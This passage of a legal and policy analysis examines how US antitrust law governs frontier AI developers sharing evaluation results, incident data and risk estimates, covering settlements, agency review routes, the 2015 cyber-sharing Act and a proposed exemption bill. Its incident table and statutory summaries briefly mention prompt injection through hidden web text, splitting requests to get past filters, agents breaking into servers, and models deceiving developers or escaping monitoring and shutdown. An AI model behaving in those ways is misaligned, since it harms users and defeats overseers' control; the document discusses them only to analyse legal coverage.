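A fixed number of months is a crude test of whether data is still competitively sensitive. The Justice Department noted that data several months old can still reflect current conditions if contracts come up for renewal only once or twice a year. A model's test results, by contrast, lose most of their sensitivity on the day the model goes on sale. A sensible rule would have the manager include a result only after the model has gone on sale and at least one full quarter has passed since the test.

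#### What the RealPage settlement requires

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage combines a delay and an event in the same way. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software relied on competing landlords' confidential data.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed that November, sets different limits for two uses of the data. The department's accompanying explanation (2025) calls them "runtime operation", when a landlord uses the software to get a recommended rent, and "model training", when RealPage analyzes data to build the models behind it. RealPage may not use data from competing properties at runtime, with narrow exceptions. It may train models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. Those models may not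 distinguish areas smaller than a state.

The settlement also shows that aggregation is not always enough. With a minor exception, RealPage's pricing software may not show landlords each other's confidential data, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age".

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, May 19, 2026), but this did not end the other claims against RealPage. Several states are contesting the company's argument that the federal deal makes their claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the renters' class actions (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). Developers that copied the federal terms could likewise still be sued by states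 and customers.

The terms fit risk data only in part:

| RealPage term | Fit with risk data |
|---|---|
| Training data at least 12 months old | Poor for incidents, because most attack data would be useless by then |
| No data from leases still in force | Good: the equivalent is no results for unreleased models |
| No areas smaller than a state | Poor, because developers sell the same models nationwide |
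| No display of rivals' data in any form | Good for launch plans and costs, but would block every attack warning |
| No talk at user meetings of pricing strategy, or of market trends based on confidential data | Good, especially because RealPage may still discuss technical problems |

The mismatch arises because landlords compete on rent, and RealPage's software turned their rivals' data into a recommended rent. A warning about an attack contains no recommended price or launch date. Settlements can also impose stricter terms than the law requires of other companies. For example, the Justice Department said it had made Agri Stats end its sales reports, rather than just change them, because of the company's history.

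Sharing dated test scores of unreleased models is more likely to raise antitrust concerns than American Action Forum suggests. The group considers such concerns unlikely for "non-economic data."

#### How anonymity fails

Totals and averages hide little when there are so few developers. Suppose A to E record these incidents in one quarter:

| Developer | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 18 |
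| C | 12 |
| D | 6 |
| E | 4 |

The manager releases only the total for A, B and C, which is 50. A subtracts its own 20 and learns that B and C had 30 between them. If B has already published its 18, A can subtract that too and find that C had 12.

The total would nevertheless meet the numerical limits in the Agri Stats settlement. It has three contributors, and the largest, A, supplies 40 percent of the incidents, below the limit of 70 percent. It would fail the stricter rule for new products in an Agri Stats subsidiary's price reports, which requires at least five processors, with none above 50 percent of sales. Agri Stats must also keep the number of contributors secret, but secrecy would offer little protection in a market where everyone knows the five developers.

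Overlapping totals expose even more. If the manager also released the total of 56 for A, B, C and D, anyone could subtract the total of 50 for A, B and C and see that D had 6.

Reporting a range protects members better than reporting an exact total. If the manager reported only "40 to 60" for A, B and C combined, A could tell only that C's figure was between 2 and 22, even if it knew B's. However, a 38 percent rise, from 42 incidents to 58, would not show. Cryptographic methods of pooling statistics, such as secure multiparty computation, can add protection, but they don't stop a member from subtracting the figures it knows from an exact total. Members should therefore contribute only figures they could accept a rival learning.

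### Step 6: Restrict use inside each company

Even a well-designed report can harm competition if a company uses it to plan output. According to the complaint against Agri Stats, the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms assured investors in 2009 that his company could keep production at its current level, saying that information from Agri Stats showed "nobody's going to ramp up". Members of a risk data exchange should agree to use reports only for testing and repair, and never to try to identify an anonymous contributor.

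In another case, the government has accepted limits on how shared data can be used. In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager it had sued alongside RealPage. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) lets Willow Bridge exchange confidential data about a building to evaluate a genuine sale, as long as nobody uses the data to set rents.

Launch decisions need their own rule, because a warning may be a good reason to delay a model. If C reproduces B's attack on its own unreleased model, C can independently decide to fix the flaw before launch, and its records should give its own failed test as the reason. This rule also has a safety drawback, since product managers who never see the original reports may underestimate how widespread a problem is.

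### Step 7: Keep minutes with counsel present

An exchange of facts at a meeting can easily turn into an agreement on conduct. The Justice Department alleged that competing property managers had shared sensitive information at meetings that RealPage hosted. Under the settlement, RealPage's compliance officer, or another person with antitrust training, must attend every such meeting. If anyone raises a forbidden subject, the officer has 30 days to send the government details of the participants, the documents and any chats or recordings.

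A risk data exchange could use similar rules, with an agenda set in advance and a lawyer authorized to stop the discussion. The rules should also cover contact outside meetings. The Willow Bridge terms apply to calls, text messages, shared documents and private meetings, among other things.

Engineers may speak less freely in front of a lawyer, and a cautious lawyer may cut off a useful technical discussion. A lawyer's presence also doesn't make ordinary business minutes privileged, so a plaintiff may obtain them. The minutes are still worth keeping, because without them the members will struggle to show that they did not discuss launches. If an urgent call takes place at night, the members can record it and have a lawyer review the recording the next morning.

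### Step 8: Open membership on fair terms

Fair access addresses the complaint that large developers are denying smaller rivals something they need. Admission should depend on published requirements that any serious developer can meet, such as secure storage and engineers on call. The manager should decide on applications, because A, B and C have a commercial interest in keeping out a competitor.

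The Agri Stats settlement gives an idea of fair terms. The company may charge outside buyers no more than the average price that single-plant processors pay. It may require processors, but not outside buyers, to contribute data in return for reports. A risk data exchange could similarly give customers the statistics without asking them for data, and charge E a fee it can reasonably afford. Each member would have to report the serious attacks it finds, but requiring a minimum number of reports would be unfair to E, which has few users and will probably see fewer attacks.

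Each additional member raises the chance of a leak. If each company independently has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking a working attack, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 10 percent with five members and 18 percent with ten. The exchange could reduce this risk by sending every member the signs of an attack but giving working instructions only to those that pass a security check. Existing members would have to pass the same check as new ones.

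### Warning signs for an auditor

An auditor will learn more from records than from signed compliance statements. The Willow Bridge terms require an annual audit of the staff who handle rent-setting and of at least 12 randomly selected employees who manage properties. An auditor of a risk data exchange could likewise check the named engineers and a random sample of product and sales staff.

| Record | Warning sign |
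|---|---|
| Access logs | Someone in sales, pricing or launch planning opened a report |
| Urgent warnings | A warning describes a rival's progress but no attack or failure that recipients can act on |
| Repair records | Members have shared a type of data for a year without using it in any repair |
| Launch records | A company moved a launch soon after a report about a rival, with no failed test of its own |
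| Messages and shared files | Engineers at rival companies use a private chat or spreadsheet outside the exchange |
| Published statistics | The auditor can work out one developer's figure by subtraction |
| Statements to investors | An executive cites exchange data to explain a launch decision |
| Membership files | The manager rejected a competitor without giving written reasons |
| Manager's correspondence | A company makes its participation depend on a rival's |

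The last sign, drawn from the Agri Stats complaint, is a participant's interest in whether particular rivals are taking part. According to the complaint, Agri Stats promised Tyson that it would bring JBS and Hormel fully into its pork reports, and a Smithfield executive asked when Seaboard would return to them. A developer in a safety exchange may have an innocent reason to ask such a question, such as wanting to know whether its warnings reach everyone at risk. The auditor should therefore check whether the developer changed its prices or launch plans after it got the answer.

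## Existing routes to legal protection before sharing

A carefully designed sharing arrangement is easier to defend in a lawsuit, but developers may want legal protection before they share anything. Lawyers disagree about how much is available. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters of a 2026 exemption bill, argues that the existing routes are too slow or too formal for much of that work.

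Legal protection depends on the type of data. Developers can share information about many cyber incidents immediately under a federal statute, at least until December 11, 2026. They can get partial protection for evaluation results if they plan ahead, but very little for risk estimates and coordinated delay.

### Asking the agencies in advance

#### Business review letters

A company that plans to exchange information with competitors can ask the DOJ's Antitrust Division whether it would sue. The Division answers in a business review letter. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* limits what such a letter is worth:

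- The Division considers only proposed conduct. The Frontier Model Forum could not get a letter for the exchange it already runs, but it could ask about a planned expansion.
- A letter applies only to parties that joined the request. If A, B and C get one and D enters their exchange later, it doesn't cover D.
- The Division may refuse to consider a request.
- A letter states what the Division intends on that date, and the Division remains free to sue later.

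The Division adds that it has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to sue, when the applicants had fully disclosed the facts. A letter doesn't bind the FTC, state attorneys general or customers seeking treble damages.

The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* sets a target of 60 to 90 days for reviewing information exchanges, but stresses that this is not a deadline. To qualify, applicants must submit material at the start, including a sample of everything they will exchange, their planned safeguards, a list of the ten largest customers in the market, and all documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal. Those documents may include legal advice that a company would rather keep confidential.

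The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be eligible for review because it has not launched. If the three companies filed a complete request on December 15, 2026, the target date for an answer would fall between February 13 and March 15, 2027. Until the answer came, they would have to wait or launch the body without it.

The Division also releases the request with its answer, and the supporting material within 30 days, unless the applicant shows good cause for withholding something. Developers would have to show good cause to withhold any working attack in their sample. They may withdraw a request at any time, but the Division can keep the documents and use them for any governmental purpose.

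The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission offered faster review during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the law firm Pillsbury, their joint statement on collaboration said they aimed to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They have not made a similar offer for requests about AI.

#### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC's version is an advisory opinion on conduct the applicant proposes. Under the FTC's rules, the commissioners may answer if the question is substantial or novel and has no clear precedent, or if the subject is of significant public interest. An exchange of test results for frontier models could meet either condition. In other cases the staff may answer. The FTC will normally turn down a request if a government agency is already investigating the same conduct, or if the FTC would need an extensive investigation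 to form a view.

An advisory opinion from the FTC's commissioners gives somewhat more protection than a DOJ letter. The commissioners may withdraw the opinion, but they promise not to proceed against an applicant that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped the conduct promptly when told to. An FTC staff opinion carries no such promise. Neither kind of opinion binds the DOJ, the states or private plaintiffs.

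The FTC sets no deadline for issuing an opinion, and Just Security reports that both agencies' procedures often take months. Companies seldom get an opinion on competition questions. The FTC issued only one in the year to September 2014, according to the OECD's *Annual Report on Competition Policy Developments in the United States* (2015).

#### The electricity and CyberPoint letters

Two business review letters concern data similar to risk data. The Department of Justice (2000) wrote the first to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. EPRI wanted energy companies to share methods for protecting against cyberattacks and information about flaws in the equipment and software they used, including the results of security tests on specific products. EPRI also expected that members might later share information about attacks as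 they happened.

EPRI promised to limit every discussion to physical and cyber security. Members would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans, and EPRI would not recommend for or against any supplier. Any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms. Each member would decide for itself how much cyber risk to accept. The department said it had no present intention to sue, and that the exchange might even help competition if it made security cheaper and consumers got some of the savings.

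Developers could copy most of these terms, especially the one on risk. EPRI's members shared methods for reducing risk without agreeing on a common level of risk. Developers could similarly exchange failure rates without setting a joint release threshold.

The comparison is weaker when developers share flaws in their own models, because they compete to sell those models, whereas the energy companies exchanged information about equipment they bought. The letter is a strong precedent for a warning about a flaw in server software that A and B both use, and a weaker one for a report that B's model fails a safeguard test. The department also relied on EPRI's ban on discussing future product innovation, so the letter offers no support for sharing results on unreleased models.

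The second letter went to CyberPoint, a security company, on October 2, 2014. According to the Department of Justice, companies would use CyberPoint's TruSTAR platform to submit technical reports of attacks and work out repairs in an online forum. They could do both anonymously and had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information. The department concluded that the platform was unlikely to help companies coordinate on prices or other terms of competition.

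CyberPoint's model fits incident data well, except for its anonymity. CyberPoint designed its platform for companies in many industries, and anonymity would offer much less protection among only five developers. The EPRI letter suggests that anonymity isn't essential when the content is purely technical.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. It gives a qualifying joint venture two protections. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, whether or not the participants have notified the government about it. If they have notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only actual damages, plus interest and costs, instead of triple damages. Both protections also apply to claims under similar state laws.

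To limit damages, the participants must notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification names the participants and describes the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register within 30 days of receiving it. The limit applies from the date of publication, or after those 30 days if the agency publishes late. Publication does not mean the agencies approve the venture, and they may still sue over it.

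In the earlier example, E faced joint liability of $120 million. With a notification on file, that would fall to $40 million plus interest and costs, still far more than the $2 million its own customers overpaid. A court can also order plaintiffs to pay the defendants' legal fees if a claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith, which makes weak suits riskier to bring.

The definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information. A project in which A and B develop a test for biological risks and compare the results would fit well. But the law excludes:

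- information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably needs it;
- information about the participants' own production, with the same exception;
- most agreements that restrict how participants market their own products or what other research they do;
- agreements to divide up markets.

Developers that coordinated delays of their own models would therefore get neither protection. A risk forecast might qualify as research, but it would be hard to argue that the venture needs to share the computing budgets behind it. As for incident data, a study of why filters miss split requests is research, while a stream of warnings about criminals' accounts looks more like day-to-day security work.

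Just Security argues that the law will generally not help, because AI collaboration moves quickly and formal contracts are often inappropriate. That is true when a researcher discovers a flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another developer immediately. The argument is less convincing for a standing exchange, which needs a written agreement anyway. The Forum's six members had signed one by March 2025. For a joint testing program, notification costs little and greatly reduces the potential damages, so developers have good reason to file.

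In 2004 Congress extended the law to organizations that develop voluntary standards, provided that their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. The protection covers the organization but not the companies that take part in it. If the planned standards body met these conditions, it would be better protected against lawsuits than the three developers that founded it.

### The 2014 policy statement on cyber threats

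In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They were responding to companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing cyber threat information with competitors. The agencies reasoned that such information is usually very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. According to the National Law Review, they would apply the rule of reason and consider whether the exchange makes networks more efficient and secure, what the information is, and whether sharing it is likely to harm competition.

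A developer can rely on the statement without filing anything or waiting, but it describes only the two agencies' views. The law firm White & Case noted at the time that it built on the 2000 collaboration guidelines and the 1996 health care statements. The agencies have since withdrawn both, which weakens the statement's basis. The statement is still good evidence of how agency staff would treat an attack warning, because it also built on the EPRI letter and its central argument about technical information doesn't depend on any numerical safe harbor. It doesn't cover forecasts or information about a model's biological capabilities.

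### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

#### What the exemption covers

Companies still worried about private lawsuits after the 2014 statement, and Congress responded with a statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. It binds federal agencies, courts and private plaintiffs, and it applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. Developers can use the exemption without approval or a waiting period.

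Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also keep the data secure and respect any lawful limits the sender has put on its use. In the malware example, B could send the 41 accounts' email addresses, because they help identify the attackers, but would have to delete the name of an innocent person in the same log.

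The Act does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts. It also does not permit exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Disclosing a launch date or repair cost in an attack report could therefore still be challenged.

#### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. It originally ran for ten years, to September 30, 2025. Congress has let it lapse twice since then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In February 2026 a spending bill renewed it until September 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine complained in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that repeated short renewals made long-term planning difficult. A stopgap funding bill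 then extended the Act to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

A longer renewal is possible but uncertain. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups have asked for the ten years, partly because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. Senator Rand Paul, the main opponent and chair of the responsible Senate committee, insists on a provision about free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

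Sharing done while the Act is in force stays protected after it expires. Sharing during a lapse lacks that protection, and Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warns that the legal risk then rises, particularly for exchanges between private companies. A lapse would not make an attack warning illegal, but the developers would have to defend it under the rule of reason, where a purely technical warning should do well. An exchange should decide in advance what its duty officer will do on December 12. It could sensibly keep sending attack methods and have a lawyer first review anything that identifies an account.

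#### Which AI incidents fall inside the definitions

The Act dates from 2015 and does not specifically address AI (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Whether it covers an AI incident depends on a few definitions, which Congress has moved to another part of the U.S. Code, according to PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions*. A cybersecurity threat is, roughly, an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify something such as a software flaw, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained in its report on the bill that a cybersecurity purpose means protecting a system or its data from a threat or flaw.

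The definitions all concern harm to computer systems and data. They do not mention who or what carries out the attack, so an AI agent's break-in can qualify. No court appears to have applied them to frontier AI, so the following answers are predictions:

| Incident | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Yes | An attack on a developer's systems |
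| An agent under test breaks into another company's servers, as at Hugging Face | Very probably | An unauthorized effort against a computer system |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an AI agent into leaking files | Very probably | A method of getting at protected data |
| 41 accounts use a model to write malware | Probably | The malware threatens other people's systems |
| Competitors use false accounts to distill a model | Unclear | May only break terms of service |
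| A user gets past a filter and obtains nerve agent instructions | Probably not | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
| A model deceives its developer during a safety test | Probably not, unless it gets around access controls or other security | Deception alone doesn't harm a system |
| A developer forecasts a dangerous capability | No | Describes no specific threat or flaw |

The malware and nerve agent cases may involve the same method. If splitting requests across conversations defeats a developer's filters on every subject, B can share the method as a way of producing malware. The Act would not cover B's adding that the method also yields chemical weapons instructions, even though that discovery is more alarming.

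It is uncertain whether the Act covers distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that solely breaks consumer terms of service. Developers could argue that their business terms are not consumer terms, or that the copiers used stolen passwords. Just Security treats distillation as outside the Act. It reports that Forum members have discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns have kept them from discussing how to counter it.

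Most evaluation results are not protected either. A test that uncovers a specific flaw in B's software produces an indicator, but a score of 67 percent for hacking ability is not an indicator because it contains no information about any particular threat.

### Voluntary agreements under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry toward national defense. Section 708 allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, but it exempted Section 708. The administration has been using other parts of the Act, most recently for fuel production in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

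An agreement takes several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. A federal department sponsors the agreement and develops it with the companies at meetings it announces in advance. A government official chairs them and keeps a transcript.
3. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

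An agreement can run for up to five years. A company that follows it has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. The company must prove that it kept to the terms, and it loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. The agency held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect that August. A three-month delay would be acceptable when setting up a permanent exchange, but too long for a warning about an attack in progress unless an existing agreement covered such warnings.

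President Trump made the finding in the first step on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum to the secretary of defense. He wrote that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. But the memorandum concerned munitions, and developers could not rely on it to protect an AI exchange without a sponsor and an approved agreement of their own.

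Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the only existing route that might protect both the sharing of all three kinds of risk data and coordinated delay. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would support an agreement on cyberattacks and perhaps one on biological weapons. An agreement to release fewer models, or to release them later, would be much harder to justify under a law that governments have mostly used to obtain more supplies. The attorney general would also have to find that nothing less restrictive would work. Developers can't start the process unless the administration is willing.

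### Reporting to the government in place of rivals

A developer can safely share much more information with a government than with a rival. But rivals may never learn what it reported, so the safety benefit depends on what the government does with the information.

#### State incident reports

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year.

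The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The 41 malware accounts would not qualify. If a serious incident did qualify, other developers might see it only as one case in an annual total.

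New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers less time to report, 72 hours after they determine that a safety incident has occurred. Neither law authorizes developers to send the same reports to each other.

Under the 2015 Act, the federal government runs an automated system that collects cyber threat indicators from participants and sends them to the others' computers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the indicators come from government agencies. The system was not built for descriptions of model behavior, but it shows that a government could act as the intermediary in an AI exchange.

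#### Federal testing and the White House accord

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These agreements let the government examine major models before and after release. They are well suited to sharing results for unreleased models, because government testers do not compete with the developers. But if the government told one developer that another's model was failing tests, or passed promises about releases between them, it could create the same antitrust problems as any other intermediary.

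Developers are not free to coordinate the terms of government review just because the government benefits. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. In a hypothetical from Just Security, several companies would like to allow more time but fear losing ground by doing so alone. If they agreed with one another to give the government 90 days each, they would be agreeing to delay their releases. If the government instead asked each company separately and each decided for itself, the arrangement would be much easier to defend.

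The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments carry little antitrust risk because they don't limit output or require the companies to send each other data. But the commitments would not protect signatories from antitrust liability if they later compared launch plans.

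### Why government encouragement is not immunity

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that informal approval from federal officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability. Oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and said that federal officials had known of the program and approved of it. The Court answered that even if officials had "winked at" the purchases, they could not grant immunity. Congress had set out a procedure for getting approval, and the companies had not used it.

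The same reasoning would apply to a cabinet member who urged developers to slow down together. Congress has created procedures such as the one in Section 708, and an official's speech or phone call does not replace them. A company can defend itself much more easily if a valid law or order compels it to act, because then it has not chosen to agree with its rivals.

States can authorize some conduct that would otherwise violate federal antitrust law, but only if they adopt a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervise any private parties who carry it out. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied immunity to a state board that had kept non-dentists out of teeth whitening, because practicing dentists controlled the board and the state had not supervised its decisions. To protect the developers' planned standards body, California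 would have to do much more than endorse it.

### What petitioning immunity covers

Competitors may act together to persuade the government under *Noerr-Pennington* immunity, which is named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to such campaigns, even if their purpose is to damage a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials.

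All five developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to require a six-month safety review for every new model, even if A supported the request because it hoped to slow C down. If Congress agreed, the delay would result from the law. But if the developers agreed to begin the six-month delays while they waited for Congress to act, the immunity would not cover them. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, the lawyers who stopped taking cases were also trying to influence a city government, but the Supreme Court denied them immunity because their own boycott had caused the harm.

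The immunity also covers only petitions to the government. In *Allied Tube*, the steel pipe producer argued that packing the private association's meeting was petitioning, since many states and cities would adopt the code. The Court disagreed, partly because the association's members had economic interests. Courts would probably treat lobbying inside an AI standards body the same way. The immunity doesn't cover sham petitions either, in which companies use the process itself to harm a rival and don't care about the result.

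Preparing a petition gives developers a reason to talk, but it does not permit them to exchange everything they know. They can agree on the wording of a proposal without seeing each other's test results. If the government needs confidential data to judge the proposal, each developer should send its own data directly to the government.

### The routes compared

A large exchange will probably need more than one of these routes. Developers could send urgent cyber warnings under the 2015 Act, notify the agencies of a joint testing project under the 1984 research law, and request a business review letter before they start sharing a new kind of data. In the table, "rivals" marks routes that protect exchanges between developers, and "government" marks routes that protect only what developers tell officials.

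| Route | Time needed | Whom it binds | Evaluation results | Incident data | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ business review letter | Target of 60–90 days; may take longer | No one; states the DOJ's present intention | Rivals: good for released models, doubtful for unreleased ones | Rivals: good for standing rules, too slow for a single warning | Rivals: possible, but no close precedent |
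| FTC advisory opinion | No deadline; often months | The FTC, in part, if the commissioners issue it | As above | As above | As above |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason at once; single damages within about 30 days of filing | Courts, in federal and similar state cases | Rivals: good for joint research | Rivals: good for studies, doubtful for routine warnings | Rivals: weak if they reveal business plans |
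| 2014 policy statement | None | No one; states the agencies' views | Rivals: only security flaws | Rivals: good for cyber incidents | None |
| 2015 Act | None, while in force (until December 11, 2026, unless renewed) | Courts, agencies and private plaintiffs; consistent state laws | Rivals: only specific security flaws | Rivals: strong for cyber incidents, weak for others | None |
| Section 708 agreement | Months; needs presidential and DOJ action | Courts, in federal and similar state cases | Rivals: possible if the agreement covers them | Rivals: possible, and fast once the agreement exists | Rivals: possible, but untested |
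| Reporting or testing agreement | 24 hours to 15 days for state incident reports; varies for testing | No one; there is usually no agreement between rivals to challenge | Government: good, including for unreleased models | Government: good, but rivals may learn little | Government: good |
| Petitioning immunity | None | Courts | Government: only as part of a genuine petition | Government: same limit | Government: same limit |

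## Judging the proposed AI security exemption and the case for new guidance

Existing law gives developers little protection in advance for comparing risk estimates, and almost none for agreeing to delay a model. In July 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill that would exempt these comparisons and agreements from the antitrust laws if the danger is grave enough. It would also cover many exchanges of test results and incident data. The case for the bill depends first on whether antitrust law is keeping developers from sharing information.

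### Evidence that antitrust law deters sharing

The most specific evidence concerns distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified to Congress that antitrust law had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security quotes him as saying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". Bloomberg had reported in April 2026 that three members were using the Forum to detect distillation, so the law seems to have limited their cooperation but not stopped it.

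Meserole is a reliable source on what the members discussed, but less reliable on why they went no further. The members would benefit from an exemption, and it is easier for them to blame the law than to admit that they don't trust each other. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, though it considers antitrust fears a central factor.

The developers have made similar statements for years. Anthropic asked a federal agency for antitrust guidance in June 2023, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. That was 18 months before the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines, so the withdrawal can't be the only cause of the uncertainty. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a main reason for the lack of collaboration.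 It also argues that legal review takes long enough to discourage busy researchers, especially at startups. Its authors have a stake in the question because their organization, the Law Reform Institute, drafted its own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver. Miller takes a similar view of existing law. OpenAI is an interested party too, because a company already talking to its rivals has an incentive to call the talks lawful. But Lehane and Meserole could both be right, because Lehane was speaking about safety talks, whereas countering distillation might involve competitors jointly cutting off a customer, which is legally much riskier.

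The risk of a lawsuit can also deter a company that would probably win it. Suppose developer E expects to gain $1 million from joining an exchange. Its lawyers see a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $15 million to defend, and a 1 percent chance that E would have to pay $120 million in damages. The expected legal cost is $1.5 million plus $1.2 million, or $2.7 million, so E stays out.

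Together, these reports make it likely that lawyers have held back joint work against distillation. They are much weaker evidence that lawyers have held back the exchange of test results and ordinary attack warnings, which developers have already shared. Better evidence would be a record of proposed exchanges that lawyers blocked, or figures showing that companies shared more after Congress passed the 2015 exemption for cybersecurity information. The bill's supporters cite that exemption as a model but don't offer such figures.

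### What the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect two kinds of conduct: exchanging information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", and coordinating to delay or limit AI in order to reduce such a risk. Assistance includes staff, software, hardware and data, so B could lend C engineers to repair a flaw. The six covered risks are, in simplified form, that AI could:

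1. be stolen, distilled, weaponized or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
2. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
3. disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety;
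4. substantially reduce the ability of its developer, users or the government to oversee it or shut it down;
5. improve itself, or help other AI do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
6. be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries or an entity it controls.

#### Exclusive purpose and the burden of proof

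The exemption would be an affirmative defense. A customer could still sue, and each company would have to prove that it had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The U.S. Senate text defines this as a purpose that leaves "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action for anything else. Suppose company A joins a three-month delay because of a failed test for biological risk, and its minutes also record that waiting will save $15 million in launch costs. A would argue that the saving was a side effect, while a plaintiff would call it a second purpose. No court has yet decided how large a part counts as "insubstantial".

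A company that receives information would also have to use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill doesn't list any, but restricting reports to named engineers and logging who opens them would be sensible. Under the bill's wording, C would lose its protection if its product team misused B's report, but B would keep its own.

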